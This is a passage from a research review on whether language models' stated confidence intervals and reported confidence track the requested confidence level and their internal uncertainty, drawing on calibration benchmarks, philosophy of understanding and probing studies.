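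Dividing both interval width and error by the true value can make them rise together even if the model doesn't adjust to difficulty. Suppose a model answers "100 to 200" to two questions whose true answers are 10 and 150. The width is 100 both times, but the relative widths are 10 and 0.67. If we take the midpoint, 150, as the model's estimate, the relative errors are 14 and 0. The larger error goes with the larger relative width, although the model gave the same interval twice. The models may well adjust to difficulty, but dividing by the size of the model's own estimate would have tested this better.

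### From no response to a weak one

Bahaj and colleagues set out to explain why models' intervals did not depend on the requested confidence level. Recent frontier models (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) do widen their intervals when asked for more confidence, so a complete inability to connect a percentage with a range, or to act on the instruction, no longer fits the results. The remaining question is why these models widen their intervals too little.

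A small average increase in width can also arise in different ways. A model might widen every interval a little, which would suggest that it underestimates how much wider they need to be for higher confidence. Or it might widen half of them by the correct factor and leave the rest alone, which would suggest that it knows what to do but does it unreliably. Distinguishing these patterns would require comparing intervals for the same question across confidence levels, because average widths and coverage at each level can't separate them.

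It is tempting to credit the change to better models, but the studies differ in much else.

| | Bahaj and colleagues | Epstein and colleagues | Qin and Andriushchenko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested at several levels | GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a Grok model | GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Questions | Financial, medical and general knowledge | Order-of-magnitude estimates | Forecasts, with background information |
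| Requested levels | 60% to 95% | 90% to 99.8% | 80% to 95% |
| Bounds | Ordinary numbers | Whole powers of ten | Ordinary numbers |
| Reasoning | With and without a step-by-step instruction | Brief, in a reply under 256 tokens | Models that can reason at length before answering |
| Response to the level | Little or none | Little or none | Present but too small |

The first two studies both tested GPT-4o-mini, and its coverage was flat in both despite the different questions and prompts, so the finding for this model is fairly secure. No model took both the older tests and QuantSightBench, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the older results and those of the frontier models comes from the questions.

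The task can greatly affect coverage. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), eleven models estimated population statistics, such as how common certain health conditions are, and their 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Coverage in QuantSightBench was far higher, even though its main target was only 90%. At least part of this gap comes from the difference in tasks, so it does not measure a difference between models alone.

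### Does reasoning make the difference?

The frontier models in QuantSightBench can reason at length before they answer, while the models in the older tests could reason only briefly or not at all. Qin and Andriushchenko varied the amount of reasoning at a single requested confidence level. With more effort, Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% to 73% and Sonnet 4.5's from 70% to 73%. GPT-5.1's coverage peaked at 78% with medium effort and fell to 76% with high effort. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* also varied reasoning effort and found no consistent benefit.

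These tests show whether reasoning improves coverage at one confidence level, not whether it makes intervals change with the level requested. In Bahaj and colleagues' study, step-by-step reasoning substantially raised GPT-4o-mini's coverage on two sets of questions, but coverage varied as little across confidence levels as it did without reasoning.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that reasoning helps. Its test, LifeEval, reverses the task by fixing the range and asking for the confidence. LifeEval gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model then guesses the age at death and reports how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the correct probability.

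The researchers measured how quickly overconfidence grew as the questions became harder, for instance because the range narrowed. The coefficient, which is the rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty, is 1 if a model guesses well but reports the same confidence at every difficulty, and 0 if its confidence follows the true probability exactly. These benchmarks are roughly right because the models' guesses were close to the best possible.

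The average coefficient was 0.73 for six chat models and 0.17 for five reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Claude Haiku 3, at 0.996, hardly adjusted its confidence. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.60 and its reasoning model o3 scored 0.19. DeepSeek built its chat model V3, at 0.78, and its reasoning model R1, at 0.05, on the same base model, so training is a likelier cause of that gap than size or general knowledge. Michael and colleagues told both kinds of model to reason step by step, so that instruction can't explain the gap.

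The models were still quite overconfident. When the guess had to be within one year, they reported an average confidence of 34% but had less than a 10% chance of being right. LifeEval also measures only reported confidence, so it can't show how models choose a range for a requested percentage. A model could be good at judging a range it is given but poor at choosing one. Even so, the results make it plausible that reasoning training contributed to the frontier models' response in QuantSightBench.

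### Tests of later models

No published test of models released since April 2026 appears to include intervals at several confidence levels, so it is unknown whether these models widen their intervals more than GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 did when asked for more confidence.

Newer work that tests only one confidence level suggests that intervals are still too narrow. *CausalDS* (July 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that analyse data, includes tasks in which the agent must estimate a treatment's average effect and give a 95% interval. Coverage was below 95% for every model on both of the benchmark's exams, and well below it for most. Stronger models did not reliably give better intervals. On the more realistic exam, the model with the best coverage did not have the best overall score, although each run contained only seven of these intervals, too few to rank the models dependably.

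## What would count as understanding confidence rather than obeying an instruction about it?

Recent frontier models widen their intervals somewhat when a user asks for more confidence, while GPT-4o-mini hardly widens them. This difference doesn't show that the newer models understand confidence or that GPT-4o-mini doesn't.

A model can obey "answer in capital letters" without understanding what its answer means. "Be 95% sure" is harder to obey without understanding, because the instruction is about confidence itself. To follow it properly, a model has to connect 95% with a range that misses the true value about one time in twenty. The two causes that Bahaj and colleagues proposed overlap, because a model that doesn't understand confidence can adjust its confidence on instruction only by imitation.

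### A surface rule that passes for understanding

A model could imitate an understanding of confidence with a simple rule. Text about forecasts often gives a wider range next to a larger percentage. A model could learn the rule "larger number, wider range" from such text without connecting it to the risk that the true value falls outside the range.

Suppose a model always goes 10% either side of its best guess when asked for a 60% interval, and 23% either side when asked for a 95% interval. If its best guess for the length of the Danube is 2,500 km, it gives 2,250 to 2,750 km and 1,925 to 3,075 km. A forecaster whose uncertainty has a standard deviation of 300 km should give almost exactly these intervals. But at 95%, the same rule gives an interval that is too wide for the number of sides of a hexagon (4.6 to 7.4) and too narrow for a wild guess at the population of a town the model knows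 nothing about.

A test made up of questions like the one about the Danube would not expose the rule. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes a similar weakness in the Winograd Schema Challenge, a language test. Changing one word in a sentence, such as "removed" to "repaired", changed the right answer, so the test seemed to require common sense. But models could answer correctly from word statistics alone, because the huge amounts of text they were trained on mention repaired roofs far more often than repaired trees.

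A model that follows a crude rule, such as giving a wider range whenever the percentage is larger, can fail when the request is reworded. "At most a 5% chance of a miss" calls for a wider range than "at most a 40% chance". The model could learn a second rule for that phrase, though, and a third for odds. Once it has many such rules, it becomes unclear whether it has only the rules or the concept, and the answer depends on what one takes understanding to be.

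Unchanging intervals are just as ambiguous, since people who can tell 50% from 90% give them too.

### Six abilities behind one interval

A good interval takes several abilities, and a model could have some without the others.

| Ability | Example | Which explanation blames it |
|---|---|---|
| Defining a level | Explaining that 95% intervals should miss about one time in twenty | No understanding |
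| Judging someone else's intervals | Recognising that a forecaster is overprecise if 6 of her 20 "95%" intervals missed | No understanding |
| Computing an interval from a stated distribution | Turning a centre of 2,500 km and a spread of 300 km into 1,912 to 3,088 km | No understanding (or poor arithmetic) |
| Having a spread of one's own | Treating some lengths of the Danube as likelier than others, in line with what the model knows | Neither |
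| Reading that spread | Recognising that an error of 500 km is quite possible | Neither, strictly |
| Turning the spread into bounds at the requested level | Moving from 2,248–2,752 km to 1,912–3,088 km when the request rises from 60% to 95% | Inability to adjust on instruction |

If a model doesn't understand confidence, it should do badly at defining, judging or computing, even though none of these tasks involves its own beliefs. If it understands confidence but can't adjust its own on instruction, it should manage all three and fail only when it has to produce its own bounds at the requested level.

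A model that has no spread, or can't read it, will give intervals unrelated to its chance of error. It could still widen them as the requested confidence level rises, as the model with the 10% and 23% rule does, so this fault alone doesn't explain intervals that stay the same width at every level. An extremely narrow belief might explain them, as a later section discusses. Being unable to read one's own spread is also a different fault from not knowing what 95% means.

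Success at one of these tasks is also weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. The multiplier 1.96 is common in statistics textbooks, so a model could recall it and compute a 95% interval without understanding that such intervals should miss the true value about one time in twenty.

Some evidence suggests that models can judge something well without using that judgment when they produce text. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), models rated nouns on 14 dimensions of meaning. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, against an estimated ceiling of 0.89 for people themselves. But when models described abstract concepts freely, they did not draw on these dimensions as people do. A model might similarly recognise a good 95% interval but fail to give one, though abstract nouns are very different from confidence levels.

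### Understanding as correct use

One possible standard is that a model understands confidence if it uses the concept correctly across a wide variety of tasks. Teachers can't inspect a student's concepts, so they assess understanding in a similar way, by watching how the student handles unfamiliar problems. Correct use is also all that matters to someone who relies on the model's answers.

*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) sets out what evidence that a model has mastered a concept should include. The model's competence should extend to new cases. Its answers should change when the question's meaning changes, but not when only incidental details do. They need not match human answers, because some human errors come from limits that models don't share. Across five experiments on legal rules, 13 models remained sensitive to both a rule's text and its purpose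 when the researchers varied the wording, the standing instructions and the response scale.

By the same standard, a model should give similar intervals for "95% sure" and "at most one chance in twenty of a miss", and a narrower one for "60% sure". Switching from kilometres to miles should not change the distances an interval covers.

### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that can define a concept can also use it. It treats a concept as a rule that sorts cases into valid and invalid. An *interpretation* of the concept is a function f that assigns 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid) to every relevant piece of text, and only one interpretation, f\*, is correct.

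People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a *keystone*. Formally, S is a keystone if it is a smallest set such that any human interpretation f that matches the correct interpretation f\* on every x in S is equal to f\*.

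Exams work for people because they contain keystones, sets of questions that people answer correctly only if they understand the concept. They work for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. A model that answers a keystone correctly but goes wrong elsewhere on the same concept has "potemkin understanding". *Position* (2025) similarly argues that a model's score on a personality or intelligence test need not mean what the same score means for a person.

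The researchers used definitions as their keystones. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to classify examples, generate an example under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

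| Task | Published failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The published rate for classifying is twice the share of wrong answers. A model that guesses between yes and no is wrong half the time, so doubling gives pure guessing a rate of 1. Generating and editing have no comparable guessing rate, so Mancoridis and colleagues did not double those figures. The models therefore made fewer errors in classifying than in the other tasks, even though its published rate of 0.55 is the highest.

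Results varied widely between subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors when it generated or edited examples of psychological biases. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed on every game-theory example they generated, though each generated at most nine. Game theory supplied 630 of the 791 edits, so it largely determines the overall rate for editing.

In a separate test, nine models generated true and false examples of each concept and then judged their own examples in a new query. GPT-4o contradicted itself on about 32% of them and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on about 1.5%. (Mancoridis and colleagues also doubled these rates, publishing them as 0.64 and 0.03.) A model that is wrong but consistent may have a mistaken version of the concept, but one that contradicts itself as often as GPT-4o did probably has no single rule behind its answers.

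*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the study by Mancoridis and colleagues had no human comparison group, and that people also memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues answer the worry about difficulty with examples of errors that people would not make, but they chose those examples to illustrate that point. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against judging machines this way, by an inflated idea of human competence.

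The post also objects to the doubling as a way to inflate the numbers. Adjusting for guesswork is reasonable, but printing doubled and plain rates side by side invites misreading. The post itself halves all three rates, although only the classifying rate should be halved, and so understates the errors in generating and editing.

Some of the tasks were hard for reasons unrelated to the concept. In one, a model had to write a three-by-three payoff table with a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes (those where nobody can gain without someone else losing), sometimes without repeating any payoff. A model could know what Pareto optimality is and still make a mistake when choosing the payoffs.

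The 32 concepts do not include confidence. The closest are the pseudocertainty effect (treating a conditional outcome as certain) and illusory superiority (overrating one's abilities compared with other people's). The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. The study makes it plausible that a model could define "95% sure" and still misuse it, but its failure rates do not show how often current models do so.

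The idea of a keystone is doubtful for confidence, even when applied to people. A definition is a keystone only if everyone who gives it correctly also uses the concept correctly. Teigen and Jørgensen's participants could presumably have explained what "90% sure" means, yet some gave "90%" intervals that they were at most 50% confident in. By Mancoridis and colleagues' standard, these people did not understand confidence.

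### Failures that hide an ability

That verdict seems too harsh, and psychologists' distinction between competence and performance avoids it. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) defines *competence* as a system's underlying knowledge and *performance* as its behavior when prompted to express that knowledge. For example, a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim".

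Firestone's best example concerns infants, who drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall. They may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists instead showed infants puppet shows, the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface. This easier test showed that they did expect things to fall.

Failing an easier test can also be further evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught one chimpanzee American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more credible that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language itself.

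Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found a pattern like the infants' case in 13 openly available models. They tested each ability with a more demanding method and a less demanding one. For word prediction, they either asked the model which word was most likely to come next or measured the probability it gave to the right word. For reasoning puzzles, they either had the model write an answer or compared the probabilities it gave to answers they supplied. The models generally did better with the less demanding methods. The gap was significantly larger for smaller models on three of the four kinds of task. In one model that they followed through training, abilities showed up earlier with the less demanding methods.

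Asking for an interval is a demanding method in this sense. The model has to interpret the percentage, produce two numbers and fit them into a required format, in under 256 tokens in Epstein and colleagues' test. Choosing the better of two given ranges would demand less. But Hu and Frank tested base models, which have had no training in following instructions, and the gap between more and less demanding methods shrank as models grew. It may be small for the commercial models in the interval studies. Hu and Frank also mention a study by another group in which models did worse at choosing answers than at producing them, possibly because that group had made the wrong options deliberately tricky.

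*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) calls the mistake of assuming that every failure shows a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) lists limits on computation and interference between the model's internal processes as possible causes of failure besides task demands. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) also warns of a double standard, in which researchers excuse human errors as slips but count a model's errors against its competence. Test conditions are often unequal too, since people may get instructions and practice trials that models do not, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes.

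Hidden competence can be invoked to excuse any failure, so the appeal is convincing only if it identifies an obstacle and the model does better once researchers remove it. Bahaj and colleagues removed one possible obstacle by letting their two models reason step by step, and coverage still did not follow the requested level. Lack of room to reason is therefore a poor explanation for those models' failure.

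Some obstacles might be permanent. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues that models often state correct principles without reliably applying them, and attributes this to their architecture. (Zhang uses "competence" for the ability to apply a principle, which Firestone would count as performance.) If a model's knowledge of confidence could never affect the bounds it gives, there would be little point in crediting the model with that knowledge. But language models in general are unlikely to have such a fixed limit, since the frontier models did widen their intervals.

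### Understanding as internal representation

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for understanding in the computations that produce an answer. Part of their motivation is the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine, now called Blockhead, that mimics intelligence by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Blockhead would pass any test of correct use, but few people would say it understands anything. No real model could store such a table, but the model with the 10% and 23% rule shows how well a much simpler shortcut can do on such tests.

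Their evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that reverse-engineers how models work internally. Researchers have identified *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular things or properties. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in descriptions, other languages and pictures, and nothing else activates it as strongly. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature influences what the model writes and doesn't merely accompany the topic.

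Some philosophers add that applying a real concept to the wrong thing must count as an error. Beckmann and Queloz think models plausibly meet this condition too, because training selects internal states for the functions they perform, and a state can perform its function badly.

By these criteria, a model would have the concept of 95% confidence if a single feature responded to both "95% sure" and "right 19 times out of 20" but not to a 95% discount, and if changing that feature changed the bounds it gave.

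Beckmann and Queloz reserve their highest grade of understanding for models that have found the principle behind a set of facts. In their main example, researchers trained a small model to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 positions, where 55 + 71 makes 13. The model first memorised its training examples and did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it got almost all new sums right. It had formed a *circuit* (a part of the network that carries out one computation) that added the numbers as angles on a circle. The equivalent for confidence would be a circuit that combines any spread with any requested level, instead of separate learned responses to "60%" and "95%".

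The best argument for examining a model's internals is that a model with such a circuit and a model with a set of habits could score the same on today's test. We would have good reason to trust only the first model's answer at 85% or on an unfamiliar kind of question.

Examining a model's internal mechanisms may also explain how it can have an ability and fail to show it. Beckmann and Queloz describe models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, good and bad, that run in parallel. In one case, researchers found a circuit that correctly follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to the content can override it, making the model less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd. Similarly, a model might have a mechanism that responds to "95%", but a stronger tendency to give a typical range for the length of a river could override it. The relative influence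 of the two could also vary from prompt to prompt.

However, this kind of research needs access to a model's internal activity, which the developers of commercial models such as GPT-4o-mini don't give to outsiders. Inferring a concept from a feature also depends on a theory of concepts that not all philosophers accept.

### How the standards apply to an unchanging interval

A model might define 95% confidence correctly, judge other people's intervals well and compute intervals from stated distributions, but give the same range for the length of the Danube at 60% and 95% confidence. If understanding confidence means using it correctly, this model understands it only partly, and failing to adjust the range when instructed is one way of not understanding. If a model can have an understanding that its performance fails to show, this model understands confidence but something prevents it from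 showing this. If understanding depends on internal representation, the answer depends on whether the model's three successes use the same feature or circuit or each use a separate shortcut.

Part of the dispute over the cause of unchanging intervals is therefore about the word "understand", and no experiment will settle that part. Whether a model has each of the six abilities is a question of fact. A workable convention is to say that a model doesn't understand confidence if it fails at defining, judging or computing when the wording and cases are new to it. If it succeeds at all three and can read its own spread, but its intervals still don't change with the requested level, it is better described as unable to adjust its confidence on instruction.

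## Does a model hold uncertainty that its stated intervals leave out?

A model might give 2,400 to 2,600 km for the length of the Danube at every requested confidence level. Its belief may really be that narrow, in which case it has no further uncertainty to report and clearer instructions would not help. Or it may treat anything from 1,900 to 3,100 km as quite possible, but fail either to read that spread or to turn it into bounds.

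Researchers can look for uncertainty that a model's stated intervals leave out by examining the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens, or by asking the same question many times and measuring how widely the answers vary. They can also train a *probe*, a small predictor that takes the model's internal activity as its input. A wide spread is evidence of such uncertainty only if it matches how far wrong the model tends to be, because a random-number generator also produces a wide spread.

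### Probabilities of the next token

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one, usually with some randomness. The other tokens it could have picked are evidence of what else it might have answered.

Token probabilities are hard to use when the answer is a long number. An answer that starts with "28" could be 28, 2,850 or 28 million, so a program has to follow many continuations and multiply the probabilities along each one. FermiEval avoids this problem because only the power of ten matters. Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for just the exponent, as a whole number, and read the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens. They rescaled these to add up to 100%, then took exponents from most to least likely until the total passed the requested confidence level. The smallest and largest exponents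 taken became the interval's bounds.

Suppose the model gives 50% to an exponent of 6, 22% to 7, 15% to 5, 7% to 8, 4% to 4 and 2% to 12. The method then produces these intervals:

| Requested level | Exponents included | Total probability | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6, 7 | 72% | 10⁶ to 10⁷ |
| 90% | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 94% | 10⁵ to 10⁸ |
| 95% | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 98% | 10⁴ to 10⁸ |
| 99% | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 12 | 100% | 10⁴ to 10¹² |

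The next table compares intervals built this way with the ones GPT-4o-mini stated when asked. The last column gives the score of the stated intervals after conformal prediction widened them all by the same amount. Lower scores are better.

| Requested level | Coverage, stated | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, stated | Score, token probabilities | Score, stated and extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
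| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.92 | 33.32 | 20.78 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.58 | 52.70 | 42.68 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.57 | 191.03 | 108.98 |

The gain in coverage is far too large to be due to chance on 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini often assigned some probability to answers that its stated intervals excluded. The token probabilities were still overprecise, since one in ten true answers fell outside the 99% intervals.

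Wider intervals can easily achieve higher coverage, though, and at 90% the token-probability intervals scored worse than the stated ones. If the scores are in powers of ten, either the token-probability intervals were on average more than five powers of ten wider, or their misses, though fewer, added up to a greater distance. An unlikely token can widen an interval considerably. In the example above, an exponent with a probability of only 2% stretches the 99% interval by four powers of ten, across values to which the model gave no probability.

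The extended intervals, widened by the same amount for easy and hard questions, still scored better than the token probabilities at all three levels. Much of the gain in coverage could therefore come from wider intervals of any kind. FermiEval shows that GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities are more spread out than its stated intervals, but not that they track its uncertainty from question to question.

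The comparison also covers only one model, because the other developers' services did not provide enough token probabilities. If the model writes the minus sign as a separate token, the first token may not identify a negative exponent. Epstein and colleagues describe adjusting the probabilities to fit the training questions, yet they present the method as needing no such data, so it is unclear whether the published figures include the adjustment.

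GPT-4o-mini could also reason briefly before it stated an interval, whereas the token probabilities came from an immediate answer. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) measured how reasoning changes such probabilities in EF-32B, a model trained to forecast news events. After reasoning, the leading answer had a higher probability on 67% of questions, but accuracy rose by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and settled on the same wrong answer 72% of the time. If GPT-4o-mini behaves similarly, reasoning may make its belief too narrow before it states an interval, and the interval could accurately report that belief.

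*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that the stated confidence of models trained on human feedback can be better calibrated than their token probabilities.

### The scatter of repeated answers

Asking the same question repeatedly works with any model, because this method needs only the text of the answers. If a model gives 100 answers to a numerical question, dropping the five lowest and five highest leaves a 90% interval.

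When the model answers without reasoning first, its repeated answers are samples from the distribution given by its token probabilities. Sarfati and colleagues checked this with EF-32B and found a correlation of 0.982 between the repeated answers and that distribution. Some plausible answers appeared in the token probabilities but never in 50 attempts. A modest number of attempts therefore tends to miss the unlikely answers that matter most for a 95% or 99% interval.

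The amount of scatter depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. At temperature T, a model picks each token with a probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the token's original probability. If one token's original probability is four times another's, the model is four times as likely to pick it at a temperature of 1, but only twice as likely at a temperature of 2.

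Sarfati and colleagues ran a smaller forecasting model, EF-8B, ten times on each of 296 questions at ten temperatures. Between the lowest temperature and about 1.6, the share of answers that agreed with the most common one fell from 66% to 30%, but average reported confidence stayed near 50%. Accuracy also stayed at about 37%, so lower confidence at higher temperatures was not warranted. The model was 13 points too confident at every temperature.

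The absolute size of the scatter is weak evidence of what the model believes, because anyone can double it by changing the temperature. Epstein and colleagues proposed trying temperatures from 0.2 to 1.5 and choosing one that gives narrow intervals with the right coverage on questions with known answers. They did not run this test because of the cost. Even if it worked, the researchers would set the overall width of the intervals, and the model would determine only how the width differs between questions.

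A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. When EF-32B's immediate answer was wrong, the right answer was usually missing from its candidates. On such questions, neither the scatter of the model's answers nor its token probabilities show wider uncertainty than the model stated.

### Recovering an interval from internal activity

The best evidence about numerical answers comes from a March 2026 probing study, *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar). The researchers gave models a series of numbers and tested whether the models' internal state before writing any digits already determined how widely their predictions of the next number would vary. They worked mainly with Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and repeated the main tests on several other models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

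They first had the model predict each next number 100 times. Then they took its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, from the last eight layers of the network. They trained a probe to predict seven quantiles of the 100 answers from these activations. (The 5% quantile is the value with 5% of the answers below it, so the 5% and 95% quantiles bound a central 90% interval.)

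The training penalty for a predicted quantile q at level τ, when one of the model's answers is y, is:

penalty = τ × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below it

For the 95% quantile, the penalty is 0.95 when the answer is one unit above q and 0.05 when it is one unit below, so the probe learns to put q where 5% of answers lie above it. Adding the penalties for an interval's two bounds and multiplying by 2/α gives the interval score.

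On artificial series, the 90% intervals for Llama-2-7B contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of the model's answers, depending on the size of the numbers, and the 95% intervals contained between 95.4% and 96.1%. On real series, such as births and airline passengers, the 90% intervals contained fewer answers. They contained 88.5% when the probe had trained on series from the same collections, 82.1% on collections the probe had not trained on, and 67.7% when it had trained only on artificial series.

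These figures count the model's own answers, not the true next values. Suppose all 100 predictions lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and the true value is 0.9. A probe that gives an interval of 0.4 to 0.6 would score perfectly, even though the model is badly overconfident. Piskorz and colleagues compared only single predictions with the true values. The probe's mean squared error was 0.0562, against 0.0555 for the average of the model's 100 answers and 0.0717 for a standard statistical method. This shows that the models were competent forecasters on this task, but not that the spread of their answers matched the size of their errors.

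The probe also predicted the outer bounds much less accurately than the median. For the series with the smallest numbers, whose median predictions lay between −1 and 1, its average error was 0.05 for the median but about 0.6 for the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. Coverage can be right on average while the bounds for individual series are far off. Part of the problem is that the lowest 2.5% of 100 answers is only two or three answers, so a single extreme answer can move the target quantile. The researchers also let the model choose only from the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability at each step, so some unlikely answers were never sampled.

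The study shows that a model's activations can contain a good summary of how much its numerical answers will vary. The researchers never asked the models for an interval, so they could not test whether a stated interval would omit that information.

### Do models report less than they could about their errors?

Other researchers have compared probes directly with models' stated confidence, but for single answers instead of intervals. They train a probe on the activations from many answers marked right or wrong, so that it can predict whether a new answer is right.

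Two measures are common in this work. *Calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. *Ranking accuracy* (known as AUROC) is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows Sarfati and colleagues' results for EF-8B and two general-purpose models on forecasting questions.

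| Model | Calibration error, reported | Calibration error, probe | Ranking accuracy, reported | Ranking accuracy, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF-8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The probe was better calibrated than the reported confidence in all three models. In EF-8B, however, it was no better at ranking answers by how likely they were to be right, so the reported confidence already contained about as much information on which answers were right as the probe could find. The reported values were too high. When EF-8B reported 93% it was right 70% of the time, and when it reported 75% it was right 44% of the time. Replacing 93% with 70% and 75% with 44% would correct much of this without looking inside the model.

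Ranking accuracy is the better test for hidden information, because converting the scale can't change the order of the answers. The two GLM models did worse than their probes on this measure. Sarfati and colleagues then removed cases in which the model's written reasoning had already revealed its answer or a probability. The probe's advantage remained clear for GLM-4.5-Air, at 0.11, but for GLM-4.7-Flash it shrank to 0.055, with a margin of error that included zero.

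A probe also has an unfair advantage in calibration because it learns from thousands of marked answers. In a separate test on competition mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues used marked answers to recalibrate the reported confidence of a model trained to report it accurately. This brought the model's calibration error to 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. The probe still ranked answers better, scoring 0.93 against 0.87 for the best alternative.

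Other recent work also mostly finds a gap between what probes detect and the confidence models report. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes did better than reported confidence in all three subject areas tested, and their ranking accuracy was 0.09 to 0.15 higher on factual recall and logical reasoning. Much of the earlier evidence came from models without reasoning training, but *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that in reasoning models too, probes that read the activations just before the answer were much better calibrated than reported confidence. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected when a model was working from corrupted input, but its reported confidence did not reflect this. Reported confidence in that study worked more like a yes-or-no check on whether the answer looked plausible than a graded estimate.

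The size of any gap between a model's uncertainty and its stated intervals depends partly on how researchers ask for those intervals. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that reported confidence changes with the wording of the prompt, while most benchmarks use only one wording.

### How models arrive at the confidence they report

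A probe can find information that the model never uses. To learn what reported confidence depends on, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the report changes too. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues did this mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B, which rated its confidence in short answers to trivia questions.

They found that the model forms an assessment of the answer immediately after giving it, before reaching the request for a rating, and retrieves that assessment later. The assessment is concentrated at the line break after the answer. When they copied the activations there from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the reported confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Blocking the model's access to the question and answer when it gave its rating had no more effect than a control.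 In a version with a shorter prompt, blocking access to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, roughly twice as many as the control did.

This assessment reflects more than the token probabilities. Six measures derived from those probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in reported confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Changing the activations where the model produces its answer had no effect on the rating. Yet the average token probability predicted which answers were right slightly better than the reported confidence did, with a ranking accuracy of 0.75 against 0.71. The model therefore made little use of a signal at least as informative as its own report.

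If stated intervals work similarly, GPT-4o-mini's bounds could be largely independent of its token probabilities, which would help explain the gap in FermiEval. This is conjecture, because Kumaran and colleagues asked for a confidence rating, not a range.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue more strongly that models have the information but fail to report it. They studied three model families at 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe's estimate correlated at 0.80 with how often the model answered a question correctly over 50 attempts. The cosine between the direction in the activations that predicts accuracy and the one that predicts reported confidence stayed below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. They concluded that the model represents its chance of being right separately from the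 confidence it reports.

A cosine near zero is weaker evidence than it may seem, because activations have thousands of dimensions and two random directions in such a space are nearly at right angles. Miao and Ungar also trained the two probes on different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a confidence rating. When they instead calculated the directions from differences between group averages, the cosine reached 0.26 for prompts that asked only for confidence. It fell as low as −0.63 when the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same reply. An interval also combines an answer with a statement of confidence, so similar interference might affect it.

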